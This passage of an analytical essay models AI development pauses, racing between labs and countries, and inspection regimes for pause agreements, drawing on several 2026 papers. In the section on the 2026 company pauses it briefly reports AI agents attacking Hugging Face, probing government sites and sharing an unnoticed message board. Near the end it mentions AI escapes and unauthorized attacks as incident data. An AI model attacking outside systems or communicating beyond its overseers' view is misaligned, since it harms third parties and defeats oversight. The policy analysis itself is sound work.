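| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one lab almost stops, it removes most of its own third of the hazard. If the others stayed at 50 percent, this would lower the risk to about 61 percent, according to a new calculation from the paper's figures. The risk falls further, to 57 percent, because the other labs also slow down. Each now has a better chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and slightly less to gain from another month of head start. But if the prize were smaller relative to the labs' other profits, a modest slowdown by one lab would make the others speed up.

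Requiring more safety work can also make labs race faster. If every lab has to use 25 percent of its compute for safety but keeps research at 50 percent, the risk falls to 46 percent, as in the first table. In the competing-labs model, however, the labs raise research to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. The labs then have no compute left to serve customers, but in this model they earn no money from doing so. A real company would have more reason to limit its research.

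The paper applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees, but it doesn't limit the speed of development. In the model, the accord can lower risk by improving safety work, but labs still have an incentive to race. A voluntary promise to go slowly wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

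Complete openness would remove the incentive, because no lab could get ahead if every lab published its capability findings immediately. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. But foreign rivals could read the findings too, which in the two-country model would mean more diffusion to the follower.

### Should customers or researchers give up the compute?

A lab that needs more compute for safety can take it from customers or from capability research. Gan compares how much each choice reduces the hazard for a given loss of customer services. The comparison starts from a lab that devotes 50 percent of its compute to capability research, about 15 percent to safety and 35 percent to customers.

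In Gan's model, moving one percentage point of compute from research to safety removes 25 percent more hazard than moving it from customers. Both moves add the same safety compute, but cutting research also delays completion by 0.11 months, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. The delay also prolongs exposure to existing systems. If safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes, that extra exposure would outweigh the extra learning, and cutting research would remove less hazard than taking compute from customers.

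Customers lose out in both cases. If they give up the compute, they get less service during the takeoff period. If researchers give it up, customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available once capability research ends. The better choice depends on how much of that compute customers can use:

- If they can use all of it, their share rises to 95 percent after the takeoff period. Delay is then expensive, and taking compute from customers removes about a third more hazard for the same loss of services.
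- If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45 percent. Cutting research then removes about a third more hazard for the same loss.
- The two choices are equally good if the customer share after completion is 63.5 percent.

The timing of safety work matters more than whether its compute comes from customers or research. The program described earlier, which takes compute only from customers and lowers the risk to 51 percent, uses more than a third of the lab's compute for safety at the start and gradually returns to 5 percent by the middle of the capability range. For the same 11.5 percent loss of services, a constant safety share lowers the risk only to 58 percent. Early safety work protects more of the later development, and it takes less from customers because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models then. Allowing cuts to research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage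 point.

Cutting research becomes more attractive as the safety program grows, because customers have less compute left and value each remaining unit more. It is also more attractive when a lab already uses a large share of its compute for research, since taking one percentage point from a large share causes less delay. Gan finds that if customers' losses are limited to 11.5 percent, the compute should come from research when research's share is above 64 percent, regardless of what customers could use later.

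Some real companies may be above that level. Anthropic's accounts imply that at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. The remaining 73 percent or more includes free users, internal use and safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64 percent. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024, but only about half in 2025.

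Gan represents the rival only by a limit on how late each capability may arrive. If a follower is racing, taking safety compute from customers preserves the lead. But the first table shows a lower risk when the leader cuts research to 5 percent and gives safety 25 percent. Customers then get 70 percent of the compute instead of 25, although they wait longer for better models. Whether this is safer in practice depends on whether the follower is as weak on its own as the model assumes.

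### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, while other developers continued. OpenAI paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training through rewards) intended for deployment. It delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28. On September 3 it began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

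Rivals released models the same month. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12 (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026), and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on August 21 (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8*, 2026).

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explained on August 31 that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It kept releasing models, and Claude Fable 5.1 came out the next day, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026).

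OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering training and other tool-using work with its most capable models. It gave no end date and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Google announced a new frontier model on September 30 (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

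None of these accounts measures how the pauses affected the probability of catastrophe. Gan's formulas suggest the lost time alone would have little effect. If one of three equal labs paused for two weeks at the start of the takeoff period, kept up its usual safety work and then resumed its old path, the industry's risk would fall from 75 percent to about 74.5 percent. This is a new calculation, and it assumes the other labs don't change pace.

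A short pause could do more if the company used it to find and fix a serious fault. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi writes that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company noticed only after the Hugging Face attack.

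## What changes if rivals can choose to pause too?

Most of the models above fix the rival's path in advance. A real rival might slow down because the leader has, or speed up to take advantage. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and is one of several papers that model what stops rivals from pausing when all of them would prefer to pause.

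### Why rivals cut safety

The best-known race model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and chooses the level that serves it best given what the others choose. More teams, or more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

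*Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other. For example, a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much caution it must give up to get ahead.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied this question for countries in a 2024 paper. They ask how the risk depends on what countries know about each other's capabilities and on how surely the stronger side wins the race.

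*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives. If the market is larger than a critical size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Such firms should welcome a rule that binds all of them, and in the model commitment devices can help in some circumstances.

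### A race in the laboratory

All these models assume that competition makes people take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this assumption on 338 people recruited online. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

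Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, but could lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

The two researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices.

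The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. In the fullest statistical model, an opponent's unsafe choice went with odds of an unsafe reply about 1.8 times as high, for a participant who had just played safely and was level in the race. Being ahead went with safer choices after both players had played safely, but this effect was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the model left out the participant's first move. For someone who had just played unsafely against a safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way. (The last comparison and the figure of 1.8 are new calculations from the published coefficients.)

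I therefore put more weight on the copying than on the fear of falling behind. Even the copying may not be causal, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. The setback also harmed only the person who took the risk, unlike an AI catastrophe, which would harm both sides, and nobody in the experiment could propose a pause.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The models behaved very differently from each other, and some that could recite the rules had trouble keeping track of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of how developers would act.

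### When self-interest favors a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a country would choose to pause even if it cared only about itself. In their game, two countries each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. The pause is temporary, so one of them still builds superintelligence in the end. The payoffs are:

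- 1 for winning safely;
- 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the winner's advantage;
- −C for a catastrophe, which both countries suffer.

With W = 1, the loser gets nothing. C then measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing, relative to how much better winning is than losing.

If both countries make the same choice, the stronger one wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ, here, is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. This is the contest function. A larger lead makes victory more likely, while more uncertainty makes the outcome closer to a coin toss. Racing against a country that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). But if a racing country wins, it causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. A winner that paused never does.

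Suppose the countries are equal, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a half chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent and its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is less than 0.5 when C is at least 1.6, and neither country then gains by breaking a mutual pause. But if the other country is already racing, pausing would probably let it win, so a country prefers to pause only when C is at least 8.9. Between these values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

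The table applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to this case and three variations. The figures are new calculations.

| Case | A mutual pause becomes stable at | A mutual race stops being stable at |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, as above | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Twice the uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |
| One country ahead (Δ = 0.1) | C = 2.8 | C = 4.3 |

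Uncertainty helps because a country that isn't sure it would win by racing has less reason to accept the danger. A small lead raises the first threshold because the weaker country is more tempted to break a pause, but it lowers the second because the stronger country has less need to race.

The paper argues that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether either government puts C above or below 1.6.

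The game can't test whether delay makes AI safer, because it assumes that a pause reduces the winner's risk from 15 percent to zero. If we extend the same formulas to a pause that reduces the risk only to 5 percent, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.0. There would still be a case for a moratorium, but a government would have to fear catastrophe somewhat more. The game also ends when the first country succeeds, so it leaves out any catastrophe that the loser's later systems might cause.

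### Seeing the rival stop

The moratorium game allows only one decision, so a country can't respond to what its rival does. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop AI at a constant speed, and each decides when to stop for good. The only danger is step hazard, which comes from the leading firm's progress, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

Suppose, for illustration, that another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3 percent if its rival paused. Once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 3 percent a month, the firm would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither continues past this point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see it and then have no reason to continue alone. But a risk of 3 percent a month amounts to about a 30 percent chance of catastrophe in a year, so firms that care only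 about profit may stop very late.

If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing forever, which makes a catastrophe certain in this model. With faster detection, they always stop eventually, though each would prefer that the other stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or never stop. In this middle range, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because a firm can wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first. Even faster detection makes early stopping possible again. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a different problem, in which the harmful information is about how capable a rival is rather than whether it has stopped.

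*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, allows firms to pause and resume. The hazard is zero as long as the best AI system stays below a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate. If full-speed progress by both firms raised their profits by 4 percent a month, and the threshold rose half as fast as capability could, keeping pace with the threshold would raise profits by 2 percent a month without danger. Both firms would do better this way than by racing if the average hazard of racing, weighted as the model requires, were more than 2 percent a month.

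Each firm must also resist pulling ahead. At low hazard, racing is the only stable outcome if firms' strategies depend only on the current state of the race. At intermediate hazard, racing and pacing are both stable, and at high hazard only pacing is. Faster safety progress favors pacing, but can't by itself rule out a race. Secrecy favors racing, because a firm that hides its best models can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

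Coordination also helps less when racing is less dangerous. In the three-lab model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if racing carries a 75 percent risk, but by 21 points if racing carries a 25 percent risk.

### What a pause by both countries achieves

*Agreements Have a Clock* applies the two-country takeoff model to a pause that both countries obey. They stop capability research, continue safety research, and then resume development with the chips they have gained. With a twelve-month pause at the start, the global probability of catastrophe is 27 percent, compared with 80 percent in a race.

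That is only two points better than a twelve-month pause by the leader alone. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer without the leader losing its position. The risk falls to 7 percent after a 24-month pause, 2.3 percent after 36 months and 1.5 percent after 48.

These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower remains dangerous until it also finishes, the risk with a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent, not 7 percent.

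A slower takeoff also weakens the result. If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the risk after a 36-month mutual pause is about 10 percent, and the follower accounts for almost nine of those points. An agreement requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research would lower the risk to 1.5 percent. With an 18-month takeoff, the same requirement would lower the risk after a 36-month pause from 2.3 percent to 1.6 percent.

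### Why an agreement weakens with time

Both countries gain from such a pause, but each might gain more by secretly continuing while the other waits. The paper studies this temptation in a separate game with illustrative payoffs. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control over the other is worth another 4. If neither cheats, or both do, they expect equal shares of control. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

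| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats successfully | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while the other cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by developing AI whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5. These governments regard a catastrophe as not much worse than defeat, so their C in the moratorium game is only 0.25, which is far too low for an unmonitored pause.

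Monitoring can change this. If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, its rival restarts and both get the racing payoff. Cheating is no longer attractive if

3.2q + 1.0(1 − q) ≤ 2.5,

where q is the chance of getting away with it. That requires q to be at most 68 percent, so inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time.

How hard this is depends on the time available. Let m now stand for the strength of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings per month if a country is cheating, and let w be the number of months in which a finding still allows an effective response. The chance of escaping detection is e^(−mw), so deterrence needs m to be at least 0.383/w. Each country pays 27m for monitoring. It won't pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, which limits m to 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if

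w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

If the leader can restart immediately, w for a cheating follower is the time it needs to catch the paused leader. This is 12 months at the start of the pause. Computing power keeps growing while both countries wait, so a secret program that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. Catching up takes 8.6 months if the program starts one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the burden of the monitoring needed to prevent cheating outweighs the agreement's value to either country, even though the visible capability gap hasn't changed.

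Preventing cheating also takes much less monitoring than catching most cheats. By the same formula, cutting a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring. That would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

### What moves the date

The month in which the agreement fails depends heavily on the assumptions, as these results from *Agreements Have a Clock* show.

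| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower still six months behind, with 41% of its progress from copying instead of 81% | 2.5 |
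| Follower still six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and no copying | never holds |
| Equal capability and compute; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal capability and compute; a 6-month lead is decisive | never holds |

(With cheaper monitoring, the date is month 31.8 because the planned 36-month pause then has too little time left for a secret advance to succeed.)

More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating, because a follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it catches up. With as much compute as the leader, such a follower would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement with this follower possible, at least at the start.

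If two countries have equal capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't enough to dominate the other country. It also depends on how much control each country expects to have after a race. If the leader could expect 55 percent instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would fail after month 10.8.

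The threat to restart must also be believable. The game uses an illustrative 40 percent risk from racing, compared with 80 percent in the takeoff model. At 80 percent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather wait than join the race, so the follower would have no reason to fear detection. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. With the takeoff model's risks, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Greater danger encourages restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but here it also makes the punishment for cheating harder to carry out.

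I wouldn't treat any of these months as a forecast for a real treaty. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, and the game assumes that overtaking the paused leader is enough to win strategic control. In the takeoff model, however, the leader finishes first even after waiting 36 months, so cheating would gain the follower little unless the follower could use its temporary lead. Even when monitoring is affordable, a race between both sides remains a stable outcome, so the right terms make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

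### Inspecting a five-year pause

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China, would need to hold for much longer. The two governments would agree in 2029 not to race, then pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centers, allow training only in audited clusters, and open research to scrutiny.

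*Agreements Have a Clock* draws on nuclear arms control to explain why inspections alone aren't enough. A 1989 American assessment of how to verify limits on strategic weapons treated collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having a response ready in time as separate tasks. A time limit for detecting cheating can also be adequate at first but too long later in the pause. If the agreement allowed a year, inspectors who took ten months would meet the standard. But a follower that began cheating a year into the pause would overtake the leader 8.6 months later, before the inspectors caught it.

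The paper suggests tightening the detection standard over time or restarting earlier. Another option would be for both countries to stop adding chips, since in the model the response time shrinks only because compute keeps growing. Inspectors would then have to look for hidden chips as well as hidden training runs, and better algorithms could still help a secret program.

Governments may find more intrusive inspections hard to accept. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data center isn't training a frontier model may also learn how to steal such a model or where to attack. The game includes only the resources spent on monitoring. If it also included this security risk, the agreement would end sooner or never start.

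## Which inputs turn a risk-reducing delay into a risk-increasing one?

A real delay would bring learning, risk during the wait, a faster restart and racing by rivals all at once, but the published models mostly vary one or two of these at a time. A small formula can combine them. Its parts come from the models above, but its numbers are invented for illustration. With these numbers, the effects nearly cancel.

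### Adding the mechanisms together

Suppose a developer pauses for d years and then carries on. The cumulative hazard from the start of the pause is

H = w(1 − e^(−md))/m + A·e^(−md)·[(1 − s) + s·g] + R.

The letters have these meanings here:

- A is the cumulative hazard ahead if nobody pauses.
- m is learning per year, the rate at which safety research reduces later hazard.
- w is the yearly hazard of the systems that stay in use, as the pause begins.
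- s is the share of A that is step hazard.
- g is the restart factor, which multiplies step hazard if development resumes faster.
- R is the hazard that rivals add because of the pause.

The pause lowers the probability of catastrophe if H is below A. With no restart effect and no rivals (g = 1 and R = 0), this condition becomes the earlier rule that mA must exceed w.

In this example, A is 0.70, so the risk without a pause is 50.3 percent. The pause lasts one year, w is 0.02, m is 0.2, and half of the hazard ahead is step hazard. The table adds one effect at a time.

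| Case | H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.700 | 50.3% |
| Pause, learning only | 0.573 | 43.6% |
| Hazard of waiting added | 0.591 | 44.6% |
| Faster restart added (g = 1.2) | 0.649 | 47.7% |
| Rivals added (R = 0.05) | 0.699 | 50.3% |
| All effects, half the learning (m = 0.1) | 0.766 | 53.5% |
| All effects, twice the learning (m = 0.4) | 0.583 | 44.2% |

Learning reduces cumulative hazard by 0.127, but waiting adds 0.018, the faster restart adds 0.057 and rivals add 0.050, leaving a net reduction of only 0.002.

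None of the three would reverse the result alone. In the case with only learning and waiting, the pause lowers risk until w reaches 0.14, seven times its value here. With w at 0.02, the restart factor could rise to 1.38, or the rivals could add 0.109, before the pause increased risk. Someone who examined each objection separately could therefore dismiss all three and wrongly conclude that the pause lowers risk.

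At m = 0.2, research halves later hazard every three and a half years. Ryan Greenblatt's estimates imply about the same pace if the gains from his ten-year plan come evenly over time. Gan's fitted yield is about 1.03 a year, five times as high, and at that rate the formula gives a risk of 29 percent with every effect included. If Gan's yield is right, there is little reason to worry about a restart or a rival of this size.

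Step hazard favors pausing unless development restarts faster afterward, in which case it can count against pausing. If all the hazard ahead were step hazard, waiting would be safe (w = 0), but the restart factor would multiply all of it, and the risk after the pause would be 52 percent. If it were all state hazard, waiting would be twice as dangerous, but the restart factor would multiply none of it, and the risk would be 48 percent.

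The values of g and R apply only to a pause of a particular length. Using the same values for a one-day pause would make it appear very harmful. Suppose instead that both effects grow in proportion to the length of the pause, so that two years give g = 1.4 and R = 0.10. If m = 0.4, the second year lowers the risk further, from 44 percent to 40, but if m = 0.1, it raises the risk from 53.5 percent to 56. Under this assumption, a longer pause has a larger effect in the same direction as a shorter one. Similarly, Gan proves that if the lab repeats its original path after a pause, the safest length for any given starting date is either zero or the longest the deadline allows.

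The formula is simplified in several ways. Learning depends only on time, not on how much compute goes to safety, and it never goes out of date. Learning also reduces all of A, although some of that hazard may come from rivals who never adopt the research. Rivals don't react to the pause. A faster restart raises step hazard in the formula, but in Gan's scenario it also shortens exposure to each later system and leaves less time for safety research along the way. In the formula, all danger ends when development ends, and the only disasters included are those caused by AI.

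### Ten versions of the safety technology

The published sensitivity tests use a much more detailed model, but they all come from one economist. They show how much that model's results depend on its inputs, but can't establish whether its structure is right.

The table breaks down Gan's results for the ten versions of the safety technology mentioned earlier. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan adjusted each rule so that the largest delay to any capability is 12 months.

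| Version | Pause with safety research | Research cap with a minimum safety share | Ceiling on monthly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | −54.8 | −58.6 | −10.5 |
| Research a quarter as productive | −20.8 | −15.3 | +24.5 |
| Research half as productive | −35.0 | −34.7 | +20.8 |
| Research 1.5 times as productive | −65.5 | −68.1 | −60.1 |
| Productivity triples as capability rises | −55.3 | −63.2 | −65.0 |
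| Half of early knowledge carries over | −41.9 | −47.2 | +1.9 |
| Learning grows with the number of chips | −67.8 | −70.9 | −73.7 |
| A fifth of safety compute advances capability | −48.7 | −58.6 | +23.9 |
| A quarter of the hazard comes after takeoff | −54.3 | −60.3 | −19.8 |
| State hazard continues after takeoff | −55.5 | −64.3 | −52.3 |

Like the early pause, the research cap lowers the risk in every version. The ceiling leaves a risk of 1.3 percent in its best version and 99.5 percent in its worst, with the same 12 months of delay.

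The ceiling is so sensitive because it doesn't limit how many months the lab spends at the maximum hazard, and slow learning means many such months. Gan then has to loosen the ceiling to meet the 12-month deadline, which makes each of those months more dangerous. If safety compute also advances capability, a lab that has to slow down must also restrict its safety research.

A steady slowdown does better. Gan tests one that gives 8.3 percent of compute to capability research and half to safety throughout. It lowers the risk in all ten versions and delays no capability by more than 11.5 months.

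Whether the ceiling raises or lowers risk can depend on how the comparison is set up. Suppose research is half as productive and the ceiling stays at its original 0.0492 a month. If Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent by making every system in the model less dangerous, the ceiling raises the risk to 82 percent. If the systems stay as dangerous as before, the full-speed risk is 93.5 percent and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent.

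The cumulative hazard, H, makes the reason clearer. Under the ceiling, H depends mostly on how long the lab stays at the limit. It is about 1.7 in one comparison and 2.1 in the other, versus 1.4 and 2.7 at full speed. People who doubt that safety research works usually also expect a high risk at full speed, so the comparison with fixed dangers, where the ceiling helps, fits their view better. But the ceiling would make the lab finish almost 33 months late, which no government worried about a rival would accept.

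### A slower takeoff

The length of the takeoff period mostly changes how much a delay helps. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader's unilateral pause leaves a global risk of 49 percent in a 36-month takeoff and 29 percent in an 18-month one. The pause removes slightly more cumulative hazard in the slow takeoff (about 1.4, compared with 1.3 in the fast one), but more hazard also remains because racing is more dangerous when takeoff is slow.

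A pause by both countries shows a similar pattern. After a 24-month pause, the risk is 26 percent with the slow takeoff and 7 percent with the fast one. The last month in which their agreement can hold hardly changes, from 18.9 to 19.1.

The best start date for a pause can change by many months without making much difference to the risk. For Gan's single-lab pause with a 36-month takeoff, the best start moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3 if half of early safety knowledge goes out of date. Waiting until then lowers the risk by only about one percentage point more than pausing immediately.

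Gan reports one comparison in which takeoff speed changes the direction of the ceiling's effect. With research half as productive and full-speed risk held at 75 percent, the ceiling raises risk by 6.6 points in the fast takeoff and lowers it by 0.3 points in the slow one. A 0.3-point reduction is little reason to adopt the ceiling. If research is only a quarter as productive, the ceiling raises risk by 15.6 points even in the slow takeoff.

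### A lower starting risk

Many readers will find a full-speed risk of 75 percent far too high. As before, shrinking every hazard by the same factor changes the size of each result but not its direction. In the last row of the illustration, the pause lowers the risk from 50.3 percent to 44.2 percent. If A, w and R all shrink in proportion until the risk without a pause is 10 percent, the pause lowers it to 8.4 percent.

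Gan reran the scenario at full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the minimum yields needed to meet both the ceiling and the deadline were the same each time. That result depends on lowering the ceiling as the full-speed risk falls, from the original 0.0492 a month to 0.0018 at a 5 percent risk. A government that kept the ceiling at 0.0492 when the risk was lower would be making a much weaker commitment.

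Gan's formulas give these results for a one-year pause at the start, followed by the original path, if the yield is unchanged. The last two rows are new calculations.

| Risk at full speed | Risk after the pause |
|---|---|
| 75% | 40% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 1.9% |

The reduction shrinks from 35 percentage points to about three, but it grows as a share of the original risk, from roughly half to more than 60 percent.

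The customer-funded safety program, which involves no delay, scales in much the same way. Gan finds that it lowers a 25 percent risk to 14 percent. Cumulative hazard falls by nearly half, as it does when the starting risk is 75 percent.

However, the hazard from the leader's systems can shrink without the hazard from rivals shrinking too. Suppose the leader's systems are much safer than people feared, but a pause still lets rivals add 0.05 to the cumulative hazard. In the 10 percent version of the illustration, the pause then raises the risk to 12.2 percent. A leader that thinks its own systems pose little danger therefore has reason to look more closely at what rivals would do.

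A lower starting risk also makes an agreement much harder to keep, though a joint pause could still reduce the risk. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk, a race between the two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* carries 28 percent. Each country then gains less by avoiding the race, so it will pay for less monitoring. In the paper's game, cooperation lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

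### Sign, size and measurement

Whether a single input can make a delay increase risk depends on the kind of delay. In the published runs, no single input makes a pause harmful if it comes near the start of takeoff and safety research continues. Research has to fail and something else has to go wrong too, such as step hazard rising steeply with speed when development restarts. With a ceiling, weak research, knowledge that goes out of date, safety work that advances capability or a racing rival can each be enough to increase risk.

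| Input | What it can change | Could anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from safety research | The sign for late slowdowns, mostly the size for early pauses | Only indirectly |
| Danger of the system kept in use | The sign, if the pause starts late | Partly, from incidents |
| Faster restart | The sign, if learning is weak | Growth in chips, yes; the danger of haste, not yet |
| Rivals | The sign for late slowdowns, mostly the size for early pauses | The lead, yes; the catch-up time, only partly |
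| Length of takeoff | Almost always only the size | Only as it happens |
| Starting risk | Only the size, if all hazards shrink together | No |

The closure rule fits partly into both groups. It changes only the size of the benefit from the leader's early pause, but it reverses the effect of the lag on research models. The lag raises global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger, and lowers it from 99 percent to 97 percent if both countries run to completion. Nobody can test in advance which assumption is closer to the truth.

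Compute is the easiest input to observe. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, which show compute spending doubling about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. This matches the growth rate in the takeoff model, but Gan calls that rate a fast case, and spending is not the same as computing power. Anthropic's safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. If research used less than about five sixths of the company's total compute, safety work's share of that total was below the 5 percent the model assumes.

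Developers could also test how well safety knowledge carries over from one generation of models to the next. They could take methods that fixed known failures in one generation, apply them unchanged to the next, and count how many still work. The result would cover only the failures they tested, but it would be better than assuming that all or half of the knowledge carries over.

The danger of existing systems is harder to measure, though data on smaller incidents might help. Whether a simple pause raises or lowers risk depends on w relative to mA, so we can judge this without knowing the absolute level of risk. If escapes and unauthorized attacks rose in proportion to the true hazard, their frequency per month of use would show how quickly waiting becomes more dangerous as systems improve. That is a large assumption, and better monitoring would increase reported incidents even if the systems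 were no more dangerous.

Learning, meaning how much a year of research cuts later hazard, is the most important input and the hardest to estimate. A government would need only enough evidence to rule out the low values at which its rule fails. In the illustration with every effect included, the pause lowers the risk only if a year of research cuts later hazard by at least 18 percent.
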